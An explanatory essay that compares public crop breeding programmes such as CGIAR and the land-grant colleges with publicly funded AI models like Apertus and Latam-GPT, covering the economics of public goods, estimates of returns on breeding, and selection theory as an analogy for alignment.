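# Publicly bred crop varieties as a precedent for publicly funded AI models

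## Public crop breeding, public AI models, and how to compare them

Public crop breeding is the development of new crop varieties with public money, for release to anyone who wants to grow them or breed from them. A variety is a named, distinct and stable type of crop plant that growers can multiply and sow. Governments have paid for this work since the nineteenth century, at first through their own universities and research stations and, from the 1960s, through international centres as well. In the 2020s some governments and public institutions began to pay for AI models on similar terms, letting anyone download the finished model, adapt it and build products on it. Crop breeders have spent more than a century deciding what to fund, how to test and what to share. The builders of public models face many of the same decisions with a few years' experience, and how much they can learn from crop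 breeding depends on how similar a model is to a seed.

### How breeders make a variety

Breeders work in a cycle of crossing, selecting, testing and multiplying. They breed from seeds or plant tissue, called germplasm. A breeder might cross a high-yielding wheat with a poorer one that resists a disease, hoping to combine the two strengths. The grandchildren differ widely, because each generation reshuffles the parents' genes, and most are no better than what farmers already have. So the breeder grows thousands of plants, keeps a few, sows their seed and selects again. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so their lines breed nearly true after about six generations. Trials at several sites over several years show which lines cope with different soils, weather and diseases. Seed growers then multiply the best lines, and breeders use them as parents for the next cross. A full cycle often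 takes about ten years.

*Science in the System* (Curry and Lorek, 2024) describes this work in tropical maize at CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico. Many traditional types of tropical maize grew more than 3 metres tall, put too little of their weight into grain and fell over before harvest. CIMMYT's breeders first tried using a single dwarfing gene, which had worked in wheat and rice, but the resulting plants were uneven in height and had other faults. The breeders then returned to selecting shorter plants each season. After fifteen seasons, the maize was a metre shorter, and its potential yield had risen 60 percent at the closer spacing that short plants allow.

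Testing was also slow. In the 1970s CIMMYT built 28 breeding populations from landraces, the local types farmers had developed over many generations, and evaluated each at dozens of sites around the world. Results from both hemispheres took two years to come in, and many participating countries could not run precise field trials.

Maize also shows the difference between the two main kinds of seed. In an open-pollinated variety, the plants pollinate one another freely, and farmers can save the seed and resow it with little loss of performance. (The same is largely true of wheat and rice, but there the reason is that the plants pollinate themselves.) To make a hybrid, a breeder inbreeds two families of maize for several generations until each is genetically uniform, then crosses these inbred lines. The offspring yield much more than either parent, an effect called heterosis or hybrid vigour.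 If the farmer resows the grain, the genes reshuffle and much of the advantage is lost, so growers of hybrids buy new seed every year.

That annual purchase gave private firms a reason to invest. By 1970, Curry and Lorek report, maize farmers in rich countries had switched almost completely to hybrids sold by private companies. CIMMYT, by contrast, at first worked only on open-pollinated varieties, because it believed poor farmers on risky, rain-fed land could not count on buying seed each season. These varieties potentially yielded less than hybrids.

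### From land-grant colleges to CGIAR

The United States set up its public system by law. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to support colleges that would teach agriculture and other practical subjects. Arizona State University's *Perspectives on Higher Education* describes the act and the laws that followed as a single compact tying education to public purpose. Congress added money for agricultural research through the Hatch Act of 1887 and for community-based extension through the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2026). Extension staff take research results to farmers and bring farmers' problems back. Breeders at the land-grant universities produced varieties that whole industries came to rely on. According to Experience Magazine, the Rutgers tomato once made up 60 percent of the American tomato crop.

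The international centres grew from philanthropy. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began the Office of Special Studies, a joint crop research programme with the Mexican government. In 1950 a Mexican official, Ricardo Acosta, proposed an international institute for maize, which led to the model of a centre that works on one or two crops for many countries. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) opened in the Philippines in 1960, and CIMMYT followed in 1966. SAIFood's *CGIAR From Philanthropy to Global Collaboration* treats the Mexican office and IRRI as the working models for the later centres.

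Large wheat and rice harvests in Mexico, India and the Philippines persuaded donors to repeat the approach with other crops. In 1971 they formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR. Lorek and Curry (2024) describe it in *Past, Present, and Future Histories of CGIAR* as an ad hoc consortium of governments, aid agencies, foundations, United Nations bodies and development banks. A committee of scientists advised the donors on priorities. The network started with four centres and had eighteen by the early 1990s. In 2023 it had fourteen centres and more than 9,000 staff. CGIAR credits its research with improving farmers' lives worldwide, but critics dispute how far its products spread, who gained from them and whose priorities they served.

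The arrangement worked because the centres divided the labour with national programmes, each country's own public crop research service. The centres bred wheat and rice and sent material to the national programmes, which could test it, release it under a local name, or use it as a parent in their own crosses. Curry and Lorek call this an "open-source" approach. Jefferson writes in *When Public Goods Go Private* that when CGIAR was founded, its centres regarded private ownership of their results as contrary to their mission, and that new varieties went to farmers free of charge through the national programmes.

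### How developers make a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. The learned numbers used in this computation are its weights, or parameters, and a model's size usually means how many it has. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents each stage of a Swiss model's development in enough detail to serve as an example.

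Building a model starts with collecting data. For the first Apertus, released in September 2025, the team assembled 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages. They removed personal information and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even where older copies were available. The next step is pretraining, in which the program assigns a probability to every possible next token and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability in future. Repeating this across the whole collection, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks, produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

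Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Apertus team trained its models on example conversations, then on problems whose answers a computer can check, then on pairs of better and worse replies. It also trained the smaller of the two models using a published charter of principles. Much of this work aims at alignment, which means making a model pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers intend. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and each request uses computing power.

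A base model resembles breeding stock in that another team can continue pretraining it on its own data and release the result, much as a national programme breeds from a line it received from a centre. Several of today's public models were made this way. The comparison is loose, because the team usually starts from one model, while a breeder crosses two parent lines.

### The public models of 2026

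A public model here means one developed mainly with money from governments or public institutions. Four such models give a fair picture of what existed in December 2026.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which supported the work with a grant. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, adds images, audio and better reasoning. It is fully open, with published weights, training data, code and documentation. The OpenEuroLLM consortium, which developed *Prelude 9B*, has a wider set of sponsors, including the European Union's Digital Europe Programme. It trained the model from scratch on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. About 80 percent of the training mix is English, mathematics and code, and the rest covers some 35 other languages. Prelude is a base model without safety training, though the consortium has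 promised an instruction-following version. A 32-billion-parameter version is also in training, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude* page.

Latam-GPT and Amália took the cheaper route of adapting existing models. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, coordinated Latam-GPT with dozens of institutions across Latin America. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, made by the American company Meta, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. SpaceDaily reported in February 2026 that development cost $550,000, mostly funded by the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA itself. Amália is for European Portuguese, which tends to be underrepresented in training data because Brazilian text is far more plentiful. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues built it on EuroLLM-9B, an earlier European model, as they describe in *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026). It began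 with 5.5 million euros from Portugal's recovery plan, according to NOVA FCT (2026), one of the universities involved. The Portuguese Government's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal’s potential* (2026) announces another 1.5 million for 2027.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | About 2 million GPU-hours of further pretraining, on top of Apertus 1.0 | Apache 2.0 | Xu and colleagues |
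| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | About 10 trillion tokens on 1,024 GPUs | Apache 2.0 | OpenEuroLLM |
| Latam-GPT | 70 billion | About 297 billion tokens, on top of Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Hugging Face |
| Amália | 9 billion | About 26,000 GPU-hours, on top of EuroLLM-9B | Open source | Simplício and colleagues |

A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. The Amália figure is the total for the three training runs in the March 2026 technical report. Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use, while Meta's licence has its own conditions.

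The table shows how much adaptation saves. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the Latin American team added about 2 percent to the training Meta had already paid for. Singapore's SEA-LION project works the same way. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes 150 billion tokens of further training, heavy in Southeast Asian languages, on top of the Nemotron 3 models. National crop programmes saved money like this for decades by adapting lines from the international centres, but those centres were public bodies with a mandate to share, while Latam-GPT relies on a company whose licence terms apply to the weights.

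None of these is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus team, told CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." Xu and colleagues write that the most capable models are available only through private companies' own interfaces, and that fully open models also trail the best open-weight models, whose makers release the weights but not the data or training recipes.

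Computing budgets show a similar gap. The whole Apertus 1.5 project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 39.3 million on the Llama 3.1 family, which dates from 2024, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. A small public model can do well in some niches. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus beat Google Translate and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of very hard translations, although every score Xu and colleagues report on that set is below 2 percent. The gap in general ability is wide, and a public frontier model is still a proposal. Any lesson from crop breeding for such a model is therefore a forecast that can't yet be checked against a working example.

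### Who has made the comparison

Writers on farming and computing have borrowed ideas from each other. According to Experience Magazine, some American plant breeders release seed under a pledge modelled on open-source software. Anyone may use the seed if they promise not to restrict the use of its descendants.

Writers on AI policy who draw on agriculture have mostly looked to the land-grant system. *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (Frazier, 2025) uses agricultural extension as a template for public outreach on AI. An article in Fortune (2025) proposes a national "Digital-AI Land Grant" system that would link research universities with community colleges, train workers and spread the gains beyond a few rich cities. Both proposals focus on teaching and access, not on how a public body should design, test and maintain the product, which is where breeders have the most experience. CGIAR has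 also become a model builder, and its AI Hub is developing AgriLLM, a language model for agricultural advice.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that releasing a model openly does not by itself enable people to use it, because someone must still supply computing power, post-training, deployment and oversight, and few can. The paper calls for public institutions to fill that gap. It does not discuss crops.

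### Six differences between seeds and models

The list below sets out the differences most likely to determine whether a lesson from crop breeding applies to AI models. It is not taken from any of these writers.

**Speed of copying.** Seed takes time to multiply. If a breeder has 10 kilograms of a new wheat and every kilogram sown returns 30, four seasons of multiplication produce 8,100 tonnes, enough to sow roughly 80,000 hectares. The larger Apertus model is 132 gigabytes, which a good home connection can download in a few hours. Model builders therefore avoid the seed shortages that delay new varieties, but they also lose the slow early seasons in which a breeder can notice a fault while few farmers are growing the variety.

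**Cost of use.** Growing a seed takes land, labour, water and often fertiliser, and most farms have the basic means to do it, but few users own the hardware for a large model. Latam-GPT's weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory at standard precision. With compression, outside testers ran the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on a single 96-gigabyte chip. Even then, somebody has to pay for the computing behind each request. Users of hybrid maize also keep paying, but only a company with the parent lines can produce a hybrid's seed, whereas anyone with enough chips can run open weights. Xu and colleagues, for example, timed the same Apertus model on their own machines and at five outside providers.

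**Speed of obsolescence.** AI models become obsolete faster than successful crop varieties, which farmers may grow for decades if no new disease overcomes them. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a researcher who blogs as vgaraujov tested Latam-GPT, whose weights came out in June 2026, against newer open-weight models less than half its size. On a broad reasoning test in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8 and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 82.9. Latam-GPT scored higher on questions about Latin American culture, at 39.5 percent against 31.3. The researcher expects newer models to overtake the weights within months but thinks the regional data and the test questions will last. If that is right, the dataset may be the closer parallel to a durable public variety, and a public programme should budget to replace its models far more often than breeders replace varieties.

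People can deliberately misuse a capable AI model for fraud, hacking or worse, whereas a better wheat variety is little help to someone who wants to hurt people. Anyone who holds the model's weights can also retrain it to remove safety behaviour. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence Apertus has against malicious use is that its models are not capable enough to help much. A public frontier model would lack that defence because it would be built to be highly capable.

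Neither a public crop variety nor an openly released AI model can be fully recalled. A government can remove a variety from its approved list and stop sales of certified seed. Farmers may keep sowing saved seed for some years, but the crop grows in open fields, where inspectors can find it. A copy of a model, by contrast, can stay on a private disk indefinitely. The Apertus team makes users accept a usage policy before downloading, which gives it a way to send updates to those who deploy the model but no power to take the weights back. Only a model that stays on its operator's own servers can be fully withdrawn, and such a model is not open in the sense that a public variety is.

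**Ability to act.** Crops can spread unaided through drifting pollen and spilled seed, but they cannot carry out instructions, as a model can when developers connect it to software tools and let it work through a task in many steps as an agent. Breeders never had to test for this ability. The public models are weak at agentic tasks so far. Xu and colleagues write that they did not design Apertus 1.5's post-training for agentic use or evaluate tool use over several turns. CSCS nonetheless offers Swiss researchers a service that runs Apertus and other models, and lists building agentic applications as one of its purposes.

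## Deciding whether public money should pay for it

Economists call a product a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and its maker cannot easily keep anyone from using it. A self-pollinating wheat variety comes close. Any number of farmers can grow it, and a farmer who buys one bag can save seed from the harvest and give some to a neighbour, so the breeder collects one payment or none, however many people benefit.

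Suppose a new variety costs $10 million to breed and is worth $100 million to the farmers who grow it and the people who eat the grain. A seed company that can collect 5 percent of that value would earn $5 million, half of what it spent, so it won't breed the variety. In general, if a project costs C, produces a total benefit B, and lets a firm capture a share s of that benefit, the firm invests only if s × B exceeds C, while society gains whenever B exceeds C. The case for public money is strongest when B exceeds C but s × B does not. If a firm would have done the work anyway, a public programme mostly replaces private spending.

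A small s is only part of the problem. *Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (Akerman, Moscona and colleagues, 2026), a study of Brazil's public agricultural research corporation, Embrapa, adds long and uncertain waits for a payoff, weak intellectual property law and the difficulty of coordinating large research efforts. Hybrid maize is an opposite case that also fits the theory. Farmers buy the seed every year, which makes s high, and that is why private companies took over the market.

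Model weights, like wheat seed, can be copied without taking anything from the original. But a developer can keep its weights on its own servers and charge for every request, and private firms have funded the frontier models on that basis. The argument that private firms will underfund the work is therefore weaker for a general-purpose assistant than it was for wheat. It is stronger for things a company cannot easily charge for, such as text in a language with few paying customers, a full training record that researchers can study, or a set of test questions open to every developer.

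Running a model, however, takes computing time, and two users cannot have the same second of it. Tan and colleagues therefore call large models "impure public goods" and compare them to a lighthouse financed by dues on ship owners. A grant that covers only training leaves open who will pay to run the model.

### What the crop record shows

Measuring the return to public breeding is hard because a country whose harvests improved was probably improving in other ways too. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) addresses this by using the dates when high-yielding varieties became available. The international centres released the first such varieties of wheat, rice and maize in 1965 and 1966, but had none for millet, sorghum or cassava until the 1980s, largely because scientists in rich countries had already worked on the first three crops for decades. The crops a country grew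 in the early 1960s therefore affected how soon and how much it could gain, regardless of how well it was governed.

The study first compared crops within the same country and year, using data from 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. Sixteen of the crops received high-yielding varieties during that period, while nine minor ones, including quinoa and buckwheat, never did. Yields of the two groups had moved together before the releases. Ten years after a crop's first high-yielding variety was released, its yield was on average 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and after forty years it was 75 percent higher. The gain built up slowly because farmers adopted the varieties gradually and breeders kept releasing better ones.

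Gollin and colleagues next converted the gains for each crop into a predicted gain for each country. After the first release, cereal yields rose by about 1.3 percent a year more than those of crops without new varieties, and yields of root crops by about 0.9 percent more. At those average rates, a country that drew half its output from rice and half from cassava would have had 77 percent higher rice yields and 26 percent higher cassava yields by 2010, or about 52 percent higher yields overall. Their actual calculation used a separate rate for each crop, and they then tested whether the countries with larger predicted gains also grew richer.

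High-yielding varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010 in the average country. A ten-year delay would have lowered GDP per person in the developing world by 17 percent in 2010. The effect on income could be this large because workers left farms for more productive jobs. Birth rates also fell, which raised the share of people of working age and accounts for about a fifth of the income gain.

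This design separates the effect of breeding from general national progress better than earlier work did, but it cannot establish how much later improved varieties would have arrived without the public centres. The ten-year delay is an assumption, though the paper gives some support for it. Around 1960, India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year, while IRRI averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. The paper's totals also leave out environmental damage and any effects that worked through world prices. Gollin was serving on CGIAR's Standing Panel on Impact Assessment (SPIA), an outside panel that evaluates the network's work, while the paper was in early drafts.

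Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria made a more direct estimate in a 2024 article in *World Development*. According to CIMMYT, they used data on each country and crop, chiefly how widely farmers had adopted the new technology and how much it raised productivity per hectare. By 2020, farmers in at least 92 countries were using CGIAR-related crop technologies on 221 million hectares, with gains worth about $47 billion a year, according to CGIAR's *New report* (2024). Improved varieties accounted for most of this, while pest control and better management of land and water accounted for some of the rest.

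An estimate like this shows how far the centres' work has spread. It is weaker evidence of what farmers would have grown otherwise, which probably differs by region. JIRCAS's *Economic Impact of CGIAR Crop Improvement Technologies* reports that CGIAR-related material makes up 60 percent of improved varieties in sub-Saharan Africa but 36 percent in Asia, so Asian farmers had more alternatives. Fuglie and Echeverria also did not try to compare benefits with costs. According to Seed World, their employers are the US Department of Agriculture and the Gates Foundation, and both the US government and the foundation have funded CGIAR.

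*The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) is the usual reference for comparing the network's benefits with its costs. It puts CGIAR's spending over five decades at about $60 billion in present value, which converts sums from different years into equivalent money at one date, and estimates a return of about ten dollars for each dollar spent. The foundation that commissioned the study calls itself "an advocacy organization" in the foreword to a shorter version, *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020). Fuglie and Gollin both sat on the study's review team, so the best-known estimates of CGIAR's value come from a fairly small circle of economists.

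A ratio of ten to one is an average over past projects, and the next project might return less. Alston and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns and argue for at least doubling public spending, but the average alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

### How far to trust the estimates

Some older estimates of returns were far too high. *The Rigor Revolution in Impact Assessment* (Stevenson, Macours and Gollin, 2018) describes a review of 2,829 evaluations of agricultural research, with an average rate of return of 59.6 percent a year. At that rate, one dollar would grow to about $1.2 million in thirty years. The formula behind the figure assumes that farmers and consumers can reinvest every gain at the same high rate. With more ordinary assumptions, the average fell to 14.3 percent, which turns a dollar into about $55 over the same period. Pardey and Rao helped make that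 correction, and they also produced the ten-to-one estimate with a third researcher.

A common objection is that fertiliser, irrigation and price policy deserve much of the credit. The new short-stemmed wheat and rice stayed upright under heavy doses of fertiliser that made taller types fall over. Seed and fertiliser therefore made each other more valuable, and the gain can't be cleanly divided between them. The comparison within countries removes the effect of anything that helped all of a country's crops at once, such as good rains or a general move to machinery, but not the effect of help aimed at one crop, such as a guaranteed price for rice. Gollin and colleagues also point to field studies in which high-yielding varieties yielded at least 50 percent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. The seed clearly mattered by itself, but policies that favoured the same crops probably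 account for some of the 44 percent.

A farmer who cannot adopt a new variety may end up worse off when others do. Suppose two farmers each harvest 2 tonnes and sell at $200 a tonne, for revenue of $400. One adopts a new variety and harvests 3 tonnes, but so many others do the same that the price drops to $180. The adopter's revenue rises to $540, before the cost of extra inputs, while the other farmer's falls to $360. CGIAR acknowledges such losses in its own account of the 2024 estimate. Cheaper food helps everyone who buys it, and the poor spend much of their income on food. That is a good reason to expect a net gain, but it does not compensate the farmers who lose revenue.

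Whether farmers adopt a new variety depends partly on their wealth. SPIA's *Estimating the Returns on Investment for Select CGIAR Innovations* (2026) reports that better-off households were more likely to grow flood-tolerant rice in Bangladesh and drought-tolerant maize in Ethiopia. Other studies that SPIA cites found larger productivity gains among poorer growers who adopted. In Brazil, Akerman and colleagues found no rise in inequality from Embrapa's work.

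Researchers also study successes more than failures. Kramer and Spielman note in *Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties* that the early policy analyses drew largely on the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. In its 2026 exercise, SPIA began with fourteen cases it had already chosen as "showcase successes". Only four had good enough data on cost, reach and impact to calculate a return, and the returns varied widely even among those four.

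| Innovation | Median return per dollar | Return exceeded with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Axial flow irrigation pumps, Bangladesh | $42.50 | $17.50 |
| Drought-tolerant maize, Ethiopia | $7.60 | $4.30 |
| Livestock insurance, Kenya and Ethiopia | $7.10 | $2.50 |
| Flood-tolerant rice, Bangladesh | $1.50 | $0.70 |

The rice had the lowest return partly because its flood tolerance helps only in floods of a certain depth and length. SPIA found that such floods had occurred 16 times across Bangladesh's 64 districts in twenty years, or in 1.25 percent of district-years. The variety's performance in a flooded test plot could not have shown how rare these floods are.

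One way to answer the objection that studies count only successful projects is to compare those projects' benefits with the cost of all the research. Alston and colleagues took nine high-payoff breeding projects and credited CGIAR with a quarter of their estimated benefits, attributing the rest to national programmes and others. That quarter was 7.5 times the cost of the entire CGIAR network, including its failures, though the result depends on the nine benefit estimates being roughly right. Akerman and colleagues avoided selecting projects. They measured agricultural productivity across Brazil as Embrapa opened new research centres, and compared the gain with everything Embrapa had spent. They estimated that Embrapa raised productivity by 110 percent and returned 17 times its cost, with little effect in the first decade. This approach answers the objection better, although the study covers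 one country and one unusually successful institution.

Any estimate that multiplies area by gain depends on knowing which varieties farmers are growing, and farmers often don't know. Researchers can now check by DNA fingerprinting, in which they read the genetic markers in a leaf or seed sample from the field and look for a match in a library of known varieties. *Varietal Identification in Household Surveys* tested this on sweet potato in southern Ethiopia. The study found that 20 percent of farmers thought they had an improved variety when it was a local one, and 19 percent made the opposite mistake. These errors almost cancelled out, so the survey put adoption at 63 percent, against 62 percent by DNA. But nearly four farmers in ten were in the wrong group, which would make any comparison of harvests between adopters and non-adopters unreliable.

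Errors in identifying varieties do not always cancel out. In Nigeria, 54 percent of cassava farmers said they grew improved varieties, while DNA tests showed that 68 percent did, according to CGIAR's *DNA fingerprinting and varietal adoption*. SPIA's *DNA Fingerprinting for Crop Varietal Identification* (2020) reports that in many other cases the older methods had overstated adoption. Identifying varieties has also become harder over time. IAES, which supports CGIAR's independent evaluators, explained in 2025 that the first short wheats and rices looked different from anything around them, but breeders have often made newer varieties resemble the old ones so that farmers will accept them. Many plots also contain a mixture of varieties.

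None of these corrections is large enough to make the overall return on public breeding negative, but they make any single figure, including the $47 billion, a rough estimate. A public model programme could easily repeat the mistake with download counts. A download is closer to a sale of seed than to a planted hectare, and the person who downloads a model may never run it, or may adapt it and release the result under another name.

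### What a funder of a public model should ask

The crop record supports public funding for a product with a small s, a long life and many users. A government considering whether to fund a model should check how well its proposal fits that description.

A decision about public funding should start with what people would use if the model did not exist. IRRI's breeders had few competitors in the 1960s. A public model today competes with commercial assistants and with open-weight models that companies give away, so its benefit is only what it adds to those. That benefit may be large for speakers of a language that companies serve badly, or for scientists who need to see the training data. It may also grow if the free models disappear. Tan and colleagues point out that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time. For a public frontier model, most of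 the extra benefit would have to come from openness, public control or a lower price, because companies would already be selling comparable models.

The funder should also be able to name the users and say who will pay to run the model for them. "Citizens and businesses" is too vague to budget for. A health ministry that wants to summarise a known number of patient letters each month in Portuguese can estimate its computing bill, try the model on real letters and compare the model with what the ministry uses now.

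Useful life can matter more than either. Suppose a programme spends $50 million at the start, and its product yields $10 million in benefits at the end of each year it remains useful. The table discounts these benefits by 5 percent a year because money that arrives later is worth less. The numbers are invented, and the outlay and annual benefit are the same in every row.

| Case | Present value of benefits | Present value of costs | Benefit per dollar |
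|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for twenty years | $124.6 million | $50 million | $2.49 |
| Useful for one year | $9.5 million | $50 million | $0.19 |
| Useful for twenty years, after a ten-year wait | $76.5 million | $50 million | $1.53 |
| Useful for one year, then renewed annually for $3 million, for twenty years in all | $124.6 million | $86.3 million | $1.44 |

The product needs to last about six years to break even. A crop variety can do that even with a decade of breeding before the first harvest, as the third row shows. If newer models overtake a model within a year, it has to earn at least $52.5 million in that year to break even. This could happen, because a model can reach its users in days, whereas the crop gains took decades to build up. But a funder who expects it should have evidence of very fast adoption. The same test applies to a public frontier model, which would cost much more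 and have strong competitors constantly releasing replacements.

The result changes if the programme keeps its model current. In this example, it can spend up to about $6.2 million a year doing so and still break even over twenty years. That is realistic only if much of the first $50 million went into things that carry over, such as cleaned text, recordings, test questions and trained staff, and if the team can adapt a new base model each year without starting again. Similarly, wheat breeders can still use the lines behind an old variety as parents after farmers have stopped growing it.

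Another option is for the government to spend the same money on access to a commercial model for schools, clinics or researchers. They would get a stronger model at once, and the supplier would bear the cost of replacing it. But the supplier could change the terms, and nothing would remain once the payments stopped. Tan and colleagues write that researchers who rely on bought access often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing. This may be acceptable for a clinic that needs good summaries, but it is a serious problem for a scientist who has to repeat an experiment.

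Funding data and evaluation comes closest to a textbook public good. A well-documented collection of Quechua speech, or a set of medical questions that doctors have checked, can improve every later model, public or private, and one developer's use does not reduce another's. Private companies will benefit without paying, and Tan and colleagues worry that shared datasets are already used in closed products. But public breeding also accepted free use by companies, and if the aim is better service for Quechua speakers, a company's use of the recordings counts as a success. This spending is difficult to defend in a budget meeting because its benefits are hard to trace to the original grant. SPIA similarly considers the value of CGIAR's seed banks hard to measure at any one time or place.

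Tan and colleagues describe how separate national projects in Europe divided the available computing power so that none had enough for a frontier model. A country with a modest budget will therefore usually do better to pay for data and evaluation first, buy access where users need a strong model now, and adapt an existing model where neither is enough. Training from scratch is justified when users need the full training record itself, or when the government has decided to pay to avoid the risk of depending on a foreign supplier.

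## Choosing what to select for

A funded programme has to decide what its new variety or model should be good at. Breeders do this by choosing which traits to measure and which plants to keep as parents. This is the step in breeding most like AI alignment. Breeders and model developers both select for what they can measure, and the result can differ from what people wanted, either because the measurement was poor or because other traits changed along with the measured one.

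### How selecting one trait moves another

Breeders can estimate what one round of selection will achieve with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from differences parents pass on, rather than from soil, weather or luck. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose the maize families in a trial average 4 tonnes a hectare, the breeder keeps a group that averages 5, and the heritability is 0.4. The next generation should average 4.4 tonnes.

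S depends on how choosy the breeder is and how much the plants vary. It equals i × σ, where i is the selection intensity and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Keeping the best 20 percent of plants gives an intensity of 1.4. Kholová, Urban and colleagues (2021), in *In pursuit of a better world*, a review that draws on more than thirty specialists, use a version that gives the gain per year:

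Gain per year = i × r × σ(A) / L

Here r is the accuracy of selection, σ(A) is the spread of the inherited part of the trait, and L is the length of a breeding cycle in years. A programme can improve a trait faster, whether or not the trait is worth improving, by selecting more strictly, measuring more accurately, starting from more varied germplasm or shortening the cycle.

Selection also moves traits that nobody is selecting. If a breeder selects for trait X, the expected change per cycle in another trait, Y, is the correlated response:

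CR = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r(A) × σ(Y)

The two h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities, and σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation, r(A), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the same inherited differences affect both traits.

In an invented example, a breeder selects for pest resistance in a root crop that contains a bitter compound, harmful in large amounts. The selection intensity is 1.4, the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the genetic correlation between the traits is 0.4, and the compound has a standard deviation of 3 mg per 100 grams. Multiplying these gives an average rise of about 0.94 mg per 100 grams each cycle. If the crop starts at 8 mg and the safe limit is 20 mg, the average reaches 19.3 mg after twelve cycles and passes the limit in the thirteenth. A laboratory that tested the crop only in the first few cycles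 would have found average levels below the limit. The forecast assumes that the correlation and the spread stay constant, which they rarely do for so long, but the Lenape, an American potato of the 1960s, did reach growers with too much of a similar compound.

Breeders can break some of these links. If two traits are linked only because their genes are close together on a chromosome, enough crossing will separate them. If one gene affects both traits, or if the plant must use energy for resistance that would otherwise go into grain, Kholová and colleagues expect the trade-off to be difficult or impossible to remove.

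### Who sets the weights

A breeder who measures both the compound and the resistance can control them with a selection index, which scores each plant by the weighted sum of its traits. The breeder keeps the plants that score highest. If growing conditions do not themselves make the two traits rise and fall together, a weight of −0.35 on the compound for every +1 on resistance, with both in standard deviations, holds the compound at 8 mg. This reduces the gain in resistance by about 15 percent.

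Each added trait also slows progress on the others. A breeder who gives equal weight to four unrelated traits in a selection index improves each half as fast as by selecting for it alone. Setting a separate pass mark for each trait is slower still. To keep 20 percent of the plants, the breeder has to let about 67 percent pass each test, which lowers the selection intensity on each trait from 1.4 to 0.54, compared with 0.70 under the index. Kholová and colleagues therefore advise breeders to limit themselves to a few critical traits.

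The standard formula for the trait weights in a selection index is *b* = *P*⁻¹*Ga*. *P* is a table of how the traits vary together in the field, *G* is the same table for only the inherited part of that variation, and *a* lists the value of one more unit of each trait. Breeders can estimate *P* and *G* from field data, but someone has to choose the values in *a*.

A seed company can choose which traits to select for based on what farmers will pay for. Private breeders write a product profile, a list of the attributes a variety needs before farmers will switch to it. According to Kholová and colleagues, many public breeders still do not write one, and the task is harder at CGIAR, which now expects its breeding to serve nutrition, poverty reduction, gender equality, climate and the environment. In the early years, donors rather than breeders largely set the priorities. The choice of later crops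 rested mostly on the opinions of the centres' managers and boards, with the approval of CGIAR's scientific committee. In 1974 that committee said the need to work on grain legumes "had never been seriously questioned".

Breeding programmes can also neglect their official priorities for the sake of convenience. Kholová and colleagues warn that qualities such as taste may get too little attention because breeders concentrate on what is easy to measure. They make a similar complaint about how scientists are judged. In 1973 a director of CIAT, CGIAR's centre in Colombia, told his scientists that their success lay in improving the livelihoods of the poor, not in the number of papers they published. Many CGIAR scientists still think their employers give publications too much weight.

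### Quality protein maize

A programme can reach its chosen target and still fail, as Curry and Lorek show in their history of quality protein maize. In the 1950s the United Nations' food and health agencies came to regard lack of protein as the main nutritional problem in much of the developing world. Maize is low in lysine, a building block of protein that people must get from food. In 1963 scientists at Purdue University in the United States discovered a maize gene, opaque-2, that raised lysine by 69 percent. The opening speaker at a 1966 conference expected the gene to improve the diets of millions of undernourished people within five years.

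The gene also made the kernels dull and soft, lowered yields, and increased pest damage in the field and in storage. It is recessive, so a kernel needs it from both parents to have the extra lysine. CIMMYT was breeding open-pollinated varieties at the time, and these soon lost their advantage when they crossed with ordinary maize nearby.

Norman Borlaug, CIMMYT's famous wheat breeder, believed in the idea. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) met with him in 1971 and had put $64 million (in 2020 dollars) into the work by 1984. CIMMYT's breeders set out to remove the faults and produce a grain that looked just like normal maize.

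By 1975 most nutritionists had lowered their estimates of how much protein people need and concluded that hungry people mainly lacked calories. John Waterlow, one of the most influential, wrote that year that the "protein gap is a myth". UNDP and CIMMYT knew that opinion had changed, but "the train was already rolling down the track," as the CIMMYT social scientist Robert Tripp put it, and the breeding continued at full speed.

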